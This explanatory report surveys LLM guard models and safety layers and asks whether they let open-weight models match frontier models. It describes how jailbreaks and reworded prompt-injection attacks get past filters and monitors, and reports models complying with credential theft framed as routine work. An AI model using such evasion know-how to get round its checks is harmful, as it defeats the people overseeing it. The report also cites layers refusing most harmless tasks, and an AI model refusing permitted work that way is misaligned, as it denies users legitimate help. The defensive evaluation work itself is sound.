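A guard model reads a request, an answer or both, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The best-known open-weight guard models are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. Their developers made them by fine-tuning small language models on labelled examples. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists Llama Guard versions with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The first Llama Guard was trained on about 14,000 examples, whereas YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026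 guard model, was trained on 2.8 million.

A guard can check the request before the main model starts work. This saves computing, but the guard has to classify the request without seeing the model's answer. For example, a compliance officer and a money launderer might ask a bank's model the same question about suspicious transfers, and a careful answer might be fine for both. A guard can check the answer instead, but the user has to wait if it checks only the complete answer, and it has to classify unfinished text if it checks the answer as it appears. Alibaba offers one version of Qwen3Guard for checking complete answers and another for checking answers as they appear.

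The guard usually has no information about the user's identity or earlier conversations. Its categories also may not match the deployer's rules. According to *TRACE*, no version of Llama Guard explains its verdicts or supports deployer-defined categories, so it would do little to enforce a bank's ban on discussing pending mergers.

One guard may also struggle to cover very different harms. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 32,460 samples that people had sorted into 15 unsafe categories. They found that training one model on all the categories creates interference, because the boundary between safe and unsafe differs for each kind of threat. They instead send each item to a specialised guard, which also makes it easier to cover new threats later.

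Another kind of guard reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *PGuard* (2026) calls these guards "native" and separate guard models "external", and tests its own native guard on open-weight Qwen models. The bank can use a native guard because it runs an open-weight model itself. Customers of a proprietary model normally receive only its text, so they can't add this kind of guard.

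### Guards that read a written policy

An ordinary guard model infers the rules it enforces from labelled examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight guard model that takes a written policy along with the text to judge, and returns a verdict with the reasoning behind it. A deployer can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach where harms are new or changing, where the distinctions are fine, or where a deployer lacks the examples to train a classifier.

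OpenAI measured the guard's accuracy by giving it several policies at once and counting an item as correct only if the labels under all of them were correct. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose proprietary model, and about 32% for the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made the guards. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores suggest. If the test used five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% overall would mean about 86% per policy.

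The lead over gpt-5-thinking is small and comes from OpenAI's internal test. On ToxicChat, a public set of requests to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than either guard. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version of the same tool, scored 52.2% on the multi-policy test, somewhat better than the version the company released.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy is slow. For biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. The guard's accuracy also depends on how well the policy is written. If the bank's policy forbids "inappropriate financial advice" without defining it, the guard has to supply its own definition, which may vary from one case to the next.

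### Reasoning text counts as output

A guard that checks only the answer misses anything harmful in the reasoning trace, such as the secret that DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated in Superagent's test.

Refusal training may do less to control a model's reasoning trace than its answer. OpenAI chose not to train its gpt-oss models directly on what their reasoning should look like, partly because it wants people to see how the models reach their decisions. It warns that the reasoning can therefore contain language that does not reflect its safety policies. A deployer can discard the trace or check it like any other output. The check has to happen before the software displays the trace, because the model produces the trace before the answer and a user may have read it by the time the guard examines the answer.

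A guard's own text needs the same treatment. gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning is also unrestricted, so it belongs in a reviewer's log rather than in a message to the person whose request it blocked. Young (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* that two of ten guard models sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of labelling them. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and one version of Granite Guardian in 11.1%. The software around a guard can prevent any harm from these answers by discarding everything except the label, but it still needs a rule for responses without one.

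### Checks on an agent's plans and actions

When a model can act, its actions may be harmful even if its text looks ordinary. A check on tool calls examines each command before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. The simplest checks are fixed rules. For example, a bank could allow payments only to existing payees. No model interprets these rules, so clever wording cannot change them, but they cover only the dangers someone anticipated.

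A model can judge the actions that no rule covers. *OSGuard* (2026) tested how well several models judge the actions of agents that operate a computer. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of actions correctly and made no mistakes on ordinary actions from a standard set of computer tasks. The models did worse on runs with added risks, where none scored above 0.48 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights safe and unsafe actions equally and has a maximum of 1.

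The software around the guard model also affected its accuracy. *OSGuard* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with a plain prompt and inside DeAction, a guard system other researchers built to check agents' actions. The model judged 57.1% of explicitly unsafe actions correctly with the plain prompt and 35.2% inside DeAction.

A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. A bank's agent might normally look up a customer's address or send an email, but it shouldn't email that address to a stranger. Some guards therefore read the whole sequence of actions and results. *UniGuard* (2026) treats these as a separate class from guards for ordinary chat and guards for written policies, and compares its own small guard with specialist guards from each class.

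*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes Superego, a safety layer in which a second agent supervises the working agent. The supervisor checks the working agent's plan against one or more "constitutions", or written sets of rules, before the agent acts on it. Users choose the constitutions, which might cover a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or a company's code of conduct, and set how strictly each applies on a scale from 1 to 5. A fixed set of basic rules, called the universal ethical floor, applies whatever the user chooses. The supervisor can allow a step, block it, change it or ask the user to clarify.

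A more elaborate version puts two screeners in front of the working agent. One looks for harmful requests, and the other adds context, such as the user's dietary needs. An evaluator monitors the agent's output and intermediate steps as they appear. Simple requests get a quick check, and suspicious ones get a longer one with more of the rules loaded.

Because Superego sits outside the model, a deployer can add it to an open-weight model without retraining. Watson and colleagues report that it reduces harm scores by up to 98.3%. But it can only check what reaches it. If the plan leaves out an important step, or a web page changes what the agent does halfway through, checking the original plan will not help. Watson and colleagues also acknowledge that the supervisor has to be capable enough to detect deliberate concealment.

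Letting users choose the rules makes sense for dietary laws but less sense for fraud, where the person choosing the rules may be the person the rules should stop. In that case, only the ethical floor can block the fraud, and only if someone other than the user controls the software.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented proprietary layer also uses a constitution, but to generate training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with written lists of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They had a model without refusal training write requests and answers for each subject, varied these with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier read the request. The other read the answer as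 it was written and, after each new word fragment, estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer.

At one point, a bug in that software let testers receive up to 128 more word fragments after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

These 2025 classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but they used 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which Anthropic developed in stages. Anthropic first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that read each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless until one knows the question. It then added a less compute-intensive classifier that screened all traffic and passed only suspicious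 exchanges to the stronger one. Later it replaced this screening classifier with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no computing.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, the stronger classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

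*final score* = 0.55 × *probe score* + 0.45 × *classifier score*.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The computing savings are large and plausible. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated only about 5.5% of traffic, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and measured against that rate the drop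 is about a third.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would find 3.7 on average, but if vulnerabilities occurred at random, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, though experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

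Anthropic has since automated some of this testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding at least as much on its own as all the participants in its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, after a comparison on its biological-weapons classifiers.

The classifiers in these experiments cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not protect a bank against a planted payment instruction. Filters can also refuse particular users often even when the overall refusal rate is low. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5's filters initially sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, which would have affected biologists but not most customers.

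Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess conversations after it responds. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not count misuse that both missed. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments support later review and do not block anything. Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and a bank could do the same with an open-weight model. However, Zhang and colleagues say that more capable models produce better assessments, so a weaker model would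 probably do worse.

### What gets past two layers

Suppose that a bare model complies with 40% of harmful requests and that a guard catches 90% of them. If the two make their errors independently, the share that gets through is

0.40 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.04, or 4%.

If the requests are of an unfamiliar kind and the guard catches only 35%, the share that gets through is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the guard's catch rate. They also apply only to a single attempt. At 4% per attempt, someone who made 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 46% of the time.

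The share of harmful requests that get through also depends on whether the guard's misses are independent of the model's refusals. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model would refuse 60 and answer 40. A guard that catches 90 misses ten. If those ten fall at random, about four will be among the 40 that the model would answer. But if all ten are among the 40, 10% get through, and if all ten are among the 60, none do. For the guard that catches only 35, the possible range is 5% to 40%. To narrow it, a tester has to measure how often the guard catches the requests that this particular model would answer, not just harmful requests in general.

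The model and its guard will probably make some of the same errors. Developers may train both on the same public examples. Qwen3Guard is a further-trained version of Qwen3, so a bank that uses it to protect a Qwen model is relying on two closely related models. Some harmful requests are also hard to recognise. Attackers make the problem worse by trying until something gets past both layers, then reusing it.

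Young's results suggest that different guards tend to mislabel the same prompts. At least seven of the ten guards gave the wrong label for 291 of the 1,445 test prompts. Independent errors would have produced about 140 such prompts, by a rough calculation from each guard's error rate. Adding another guard of the same type will therefore help less than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

Combining different types of layer seems to help more than combining layers of the same type. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and an external classifier together stopped more attacks than two external classifiers did. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers, even though all of them learned from similar data. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights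 did almost as well.

### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a guard blocks can be harmless, even if it wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the bank's model receives 100,000 requests and one in 1,000 is harmful, the guard blocks 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 4% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

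The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the blocked requests to be harmful. A second check can get close to this with fewer resources. If a slower guard reviews the 2,088 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest, the system blocks about 86 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. That is slightly fewer harmful requests than the first guard blocks alone, but only a twentieth as many harmless ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's two-stage systems both use this approach. The calculation again assumes that the guards' errors are independent, but a request that misleads the first guard may well mislead the second.

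False-alarm rates in published tests are often well above 2%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip whose developers also trained their own guards, reports that Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless test items, while the developers' larger guard flagged 9.8%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version flagged 82.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard's smaller version 90.5% and Llama Guard 4 only 10.6%. The developers were comparing these guards with their own product, and test items are generally harder than everyday traffic, so a bank should expect fewer false alarms, though even a tenth of these rates would frustrate a lot of staff.

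### Comparing guard models

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, notes that there is no common standard for testing guards. Their ranking can change with the test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 English samples. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught the largest share of unsafe samples, 84.0%, and MetaHateBERT, a small classifier for hate speech, caught the smallest, 15.8%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 24.9%, although both are much larger than Qwen3Guard.

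Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and it leads because Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have caught 46.8% of unsafe samples and come tenth. The published figures also imply that, as scored, it flagged about 46% of the samples labelled safe. Harsh and colleagues argue that catching harmful content matters most, but that seems the wrong priority for a bank, whose traffic is almost all harmless. On Youden's J, which also penalises false alarms, Nvidia's Nemotron guard scores 0.46 and Qwen3Guard 0.38.

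The labels are doubtful. About 85% of the samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and were labeled safe or unsafe using an automatic toxicity score. A guard built to stop dangerous requests could reasonably let some insults and swearing pass. On HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests, the top five guards each caught at least 99%.

gpt-oss-safeguard shows how much the choice of test matters. It flagged only about 7% of the safe samples in Harsh and colleagues' comparison, but 90.5% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench in *Exstill*. The prompts were very different, and the two teams may also have given it different policies. Either way, a deployer could not have predicted one result from the other.

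Developers may also have tuned their guards to the public datasets that most of these tests use. Young therefore wrote 145 new prompts and compared the guards' results on them with those on 1,300 public prompts. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional context. The table gives each guard's accuracy, the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that it labelled correctly.

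| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Share of all harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

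Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard on public prompts, but its accuracy fell by 57 points on the new ones. Young suggests that guards may have learned the style of public benchmarks or seen the prompts in training, but acknowledges that the new prompts could be a different kind of test. There is some support for the new prompts being a different kind of test, since one of them asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that allows this question has arguably made no mistake.

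Young recommends judging guards by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts, which would favour Granite Guardian 3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3-1B. But 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 93%. Those two guards blocked more than a third of harmless prompts, which probably raised their scores on the new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3-8B looks like a better choice because it had far fewer false alarms and did about as well on the new prompts, given a margin of error of about eight points. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85% and 86% for the company's best guards on 40 public datasets. Those scores are close to what Young found on public prompts, but almost 40 points above the result on new ones.

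We can estimate the catch rate in the earlier calculation from accuracy, which also counts harmless prompts labelled correctly. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts it got right, it caught between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones. If a bare model complied with 40% of requests like these and its errors were independent of Qwen3Guard's, between 25% and 28% of the harmful requests would still get through.

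## Whether a safety layer makes an open-weight model match a frontier model

In the closest published comparison, an open-weight DeepSeek model with a safety layer scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Pro without one and slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Pro with the same layer. However, the test mostly measured whether agents used their tools correctly, and the layer ran on a proprietary model. There is much less evidence that an open-weight model with a safety layer can match a frontier service when an attacker adapts to the defences.

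### What a claim of parity has to specify

If the bank wants to show that its guarded open-weight model is as safe as a proprietary service, it has to name a measure, because a system can do well on fraud and badly on planted instructions. The measure could be the share of fraudulent requests that each system helps with, or the cost of a jailbreak, as in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The bank also has to describe the attacker, because the gap between the systems can depend on it. In Ubicloud's study, Kimi K2.6 was about one point behind Claude Opus 4.8 on fixed prompts but 32 points behind against an attacker that adapted.

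The bank has to report over-refusal for both systems, since it could otherwise match any service's safety by blocking more requests. It also has to say whether the proprietary model has its own safety layer. If the bank is choosing between two products, it should compare its system with the full service, including filters. To compare the models themselves, it should put the same layer around both or use neither model with a layer.

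No finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the bank also needs a margin, which is the largest difference it will treat as no difference. The bank should set the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that its system meets.

Suppose testers send 100 attacks to each system, and four succeed against the bank's system and two against the proprietary service. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of

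0.04 − 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.02 × 0.98/100),

or −2.7 to +6.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and it is tempting to conclude that the two systems are equally safe. But these results would also be unsurprising if the bank's system were 6 points worse. They do not establish parity within 2 points.

The usual test for parity considers two possibilities, that the bank's system is at least 2 points worse and that it is at least 2 points better. It establishes parity only if the data count strongly against both. In practice, the 90% interval has to lie entirely between −2 and +2, and here it runs from −2.0 to +6.0. (If the bank would be happy to find its own system safer, only the upper limit matters.)

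If both systems had a true failure rate of 3%, the bank would need to run about 1,250 attacks on each for an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. If the true rates were 4% and 2%, more testing would not help, because they would differ by the full 2 points.

### Guarded agents on the same tasks

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office tasks, such as listing a customer's recent orders. An agent passed only if it called the right tools with the right arguments in the right order and then gave an accurate answer. In 182 of the tasks, the tools' output had a problem, such as an error message, missing data or a planted instruction.

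The researchers built three guardrails that run before each tool call. One checks for missing or implausible arguments, a second for a required tool the agent has skipped, and a third for irrelevant or repeated calls. If any guardrail finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can try again, up to twice. After that, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

For comparison, Naik and colleagues also tried adding safety instructions to the system prompt. They tested the guardrails only in LlamaIndex, one of the study's three agent frameworks. The table shows each model's LlamaIndex score without added safeguards, and that score plus the reported gains.

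| Model | Bare | With safety instructions | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 64.2 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.4 |

The guardrails cut DeepSeek's deficit against GPT-5.2 Pro from 6.6 points to 1.7. Guarded DeepSeek also scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro without guardrails. It was still 7.5 points behind guarded Claude Opus 4.5, so whether the layer closed the gap depends on which frontier model is used for comparison.

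The small differences are too imprecise to support a claim of parity within 2 points. With 580 tasks per model, the difference between two scores near 72% has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points either way. All the models did the same tasks, so a paired analysis would probably narrow the interval. The gap also varies with the framework. Without guardrails, DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.2 Pro by 3.0 points in LangChain and by 9.1 in Vectara, the platform sold by the company that employs most of the researchers.

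Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered all three guardrails, generated the tasks and expected answers (which people then reviewed), and graded the results. The guarded DeepSeek system was therefore an open-weight model supervised by a proprietary one, and some of its gain may come from being steered towards Claude Sonnet 4.5's expected answers. People agreed with 56 of the 60 grades they checked, so the grading seems mostly sound, but that does not rule out this bias.

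A bank that used an open-weight guard instead might see a smaller gain. It might not lose much, though, because instructions alone gave DeepSeek 5.5 of the 7.7 points it gained.

The score also measures safety only loosely. An agent that books a meeting without checking the calendar fails in the same way as one that obeys a planted instruction, and more than two thirds of the tasks involve no attack or malfunction.

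### A critic made from the same model

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested a safety layer that can run entirely on an open-weight model. A second copy of the model is told to check the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, false or sycophantic content (telling users what they want to hear), and the first copy can then revise its answer once.

Gringras collected 62,808 responses from six models, with and without scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 of them. Four benchmarks tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether the model refuses the right requests. The table gives the share of responses that counted as safe across all four.

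| Model | Bare | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.9% |

With the critic, both open-weight models scored 2.6 points below bare GPT-5.2 but 1.3 points above GPT-5.2 with a critic, partly because the critic lowered GPT-5.2's score. Either way, they were at least 13 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. Gringras used that model to build much of the testing software and acknowledges that this may have favoured it, though probably not by 13 points.

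The critic also made models too cautious on the bias benchmark, which asks questions about short passages. Some passages do not contain the answer, and the model should then say that it can't tell. With the critic, accuracy on these unanswerable questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, as models replied "unknown" more often even when the passage gave the answer.

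Gringras tested for parity with a preregistered margin of 2 points, but compared models with and without a scaffold, not open-weight models with proprietary ones. Averaged over all six models, the critic lowered the score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to −0.3, so the average effect was within the margin. That average combines a gain of 3.8 points for Llama 4 with a loss of 3.9 for GPT-5.2, so a bank could learn very little from it about its own model.

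### Attacks through tools, memory and prompts

In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a layer against deliberate attacks, which the critic study did not include. The attacks targeted a team of AI agents in which one plans, others consult tools and stored notes, and another writes the answer. The layer checks text at six points where it passes between parts of the system.

Each check is simple. A small program converts every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its similarity to 20 known attack phrases. If the highest similarity is at least 0.60, the program blocks the text. If it is between 0.42 and 0.60, the program keeps only the first two sentences. A check takes about 5 milliseconds and does not depend on which model runs the agents. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the agents' outputs for safety at a later stage.)

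The table shows attack success rates without the layer, then with it. Each rate comes from 30 attempts to get a harmless marker phrase into the final answer.

| Where the attack enters | GPT-5 on Azure | Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Stored notes | 0% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The user's prompt | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
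| Reworded to avoid the listed phrases | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

With the layer, no attack through a tool's result or stored notes succeeded, including those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which faced only this type of attack. But success rates were near zero without the layer too. Llama handled all 90 tool and memory attacks safely by itself. On GPT-5, the content filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud service stopped 54, and the model handled the other 36.

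Hossain and colleagues call protection that comes from a model or provider "borrowed safety", because an operator who switches models or providers may lose it. This risk seems a better argument for the safety layer than the tool and memory results, where the layer had little to improve.

Thirty attempts are also too few to show parity. If no attack succeeds in 30 tries, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing that even one system's rate is below 2% would take about 150 tries without a success.

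The layer greatly reduced the success of attacks in the user's prompt. With it, attacks succeeded less often against both small open-weight models than against GPT-5, whether or not GPT-5 also had the layer. The difference between the guarded systems is not reliable, though, since one attack succeeded against Qwen, three against Llama and five against GPT-5. In another run with the same settings, only two attacks succeeded against GPT-5.

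Rewording the attack removed nearly all of this benefit. Only the model or a provider's filter could then stop the attack, and all three systems failed more than half the time. The operator could lower the blocking threshold to 0.15, at which the layer stopped every ordinary prompt attack, but it would probably also block a large share of harmless text.

A Claude-based classifier that checked the user's prompt did much better. With it in place, none of the 30 reworded attacks succeeded against Qwen or Llama, but 43% succeeded against GPT-5. This is odd because the classifier reads the prompt before the agents do, so it should catch the same attacks whichever model the agents use. Until someone explains the difference, the zero success rates for the open-weight models deserve some caution.

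Hossain and colleagues conclude that a provider filter matters more than whether a model is open. They show that an open-weight model can resist tool and memory attacks as well as a proprietary one. For attacks in the prompt, however, they compared one large proprietary model behind a filter with two small unfiltered open-weight models, so the difference could come from the filter, the model's size or its training.

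### Refusing harmful tasks and harmless ones

Superego, the supervising agent that checks another agent's plan against written rules, produced the largest improvement in any of these studies. Watson and colleagues report that it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's harm score by 98.3%, from 0.277 to 0.0047, on the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. Its results on the benchmark's harmless tasks were much less impressive.

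| System | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bare | 52.6% | about 5% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first Superego | 99.4% | about 75% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bare | 72.0% | 2.3% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first Superego | 100% | 52.3% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, tuned Superego | 96.6% | 2.3% | 0.94 |

The first version of Superego made both models worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, as measured by Youden's J, which penalises refusals of harmless tasks. Watson and colleagues reviewed 19 refusals of tasks labelled harmless and thought 11 were justified, for example because a task looked like gift-card fraud. But a layer that refuses three quarters of the tasks labelled harmless would still be hard to use.

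The researchers then clarified Superego's instructions, for example by telling it to assume that users are authorised to use their own accounts. With Claude Sonnet 4, refusals of harmless tasks fell back to the bare model's rate, and Superego still stopped almost all the harmful tasks. However, the researchers made these changes after looking at refusals on the same benchmark, so performance on new tasks would probably be somewhat worse. On Gemini, an earlier round of changes reduced refusals of harmless tasks only to about 50%.

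These tests show how a safety layer might bring an open-weight model up to frontier level, but not that Superego can, because both models tested are proprietary. The two models' refusal rates on harmful tasks were 19 points apart without Superego and less than one point apart with its first version. A layer that refuses almost every harmful task will produce similar refusal rates whichever model it is added to.

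Watson and colleagues also tried older jailbreaks from HarmBench, which succeeded 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Superego and 0.7% of the time against GPT-4o without it. With almost 4,000 attempts on each system, the 95% interval for this 1.4-point difference is roughly 0.8 to 1.9. Gemini with Superego therefore matches GPT-4o without it by the 2-point standard, even though attacks succeeded against Gemini three times as often. When failures are rare, a bank would do better to state its margin as a ratio or as a much smaller number of points.

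### How measurement can create or hide parity

A test's format can change the safety gap more than a safety layer does. Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models gave safe answers more often in open-ended form, by about 5 points on social bias, 6 on truthfulness and 20 on sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so these changes reflect the scoring as well as the format. The table shows the share of answers that were not sycophantic.

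| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 32.1% | 48.6% |

DeepSeek was 25 points behind GPT-5.2 on multiple choice and 11 points behind on open-ended questions. It was 10 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on multiple choice and 26 points behind on open-ended questions. Someone could therefore make DeepSeek look closer to either model by choosing which question format to report.

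A scaffold can also make an open-weight model appear to match a frontier model by lowering the frontier model's score. In a map-reduce scaffold, a model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell from 85.2% to 69.7% with this scaffold, while Llama 4's rose only from 67.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank from 18.2 points to 1.8.

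Most of this seems to be a measurement problem. When the scaffold split multiple-choice questions, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras restored them for a sample of 200 questions and found that Opus regained about 91% of what it had lost on those questions, while Llama 4, which had lost less, regained nothing.

The measured benefit of a safety layer can also depend on which model judges the answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt for medical questions that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, and to avoid a definite diagnosis if there isn't enough. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the prompt cut unsafe overconfidence across four proprietary models from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.6 points. The drop was only 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers.

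Three doctors also reviewed samples of the answers. Measured against their majority view, GPT-5.4-nano caught every unsafe answer but wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones. If a judge flags safe answers that often, a system can appear to catch up by writing in a style the judge flags less often. A claim that two systems are within 2 points of each other therefore requires a judge that makes similar errors on both, or human review to correct for the difference.

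Afrasyab's experiment also shows why it can be misleading to compare a guarded open-weight model with a bare frontier model. On a subset of questions, just asking for an answer under set headings reduced overconfidence by 9.0 points, and adding the instruction to hold back reduced it by another 14.8. The headings therefore accounted for about 38% of the improvement. A frontier model might gain as much from the same headings, so a fair test would give them to both models.

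Running each prompt once can miss rare failures in either system. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches an agent's possible responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that it stays safe. The method found unsafe actions on prompts where a single run had looked safe. But it requires control over how the model generates text, which a bank has with an open-weight model and normally lacks with a proprietary service. The bank could therefore find rare failures in its own system that it would miss in the proprietary one.

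### Blocked content and the model's own judgement

A safety layer can replace a model's refusals when the harm is visible in the text. The Next Web describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. A deployer could in principle close that gap with a guard model, but the guard would have to catch every harmful request, because GLM-5.2 refused none in these tests.

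The same applies to actions that a fixed rule can describe. For example, a rule that limits the bank's payments to existing payees can equal or exceed a frontier model's protection against planted payment instructions, because the rule does not rely on a model's judgement.

Harm is much harder to block when the same action could be legitimate. In one set of tests by Chen and colleagues, direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70.0% of the time overall but only 25.0% of the time when the task was to generate illegal content. The model often complied with requests to steal credentials, weaken access permissions or profile people when these were framed as normal operations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety training, which left the model less able to reason about such requests.

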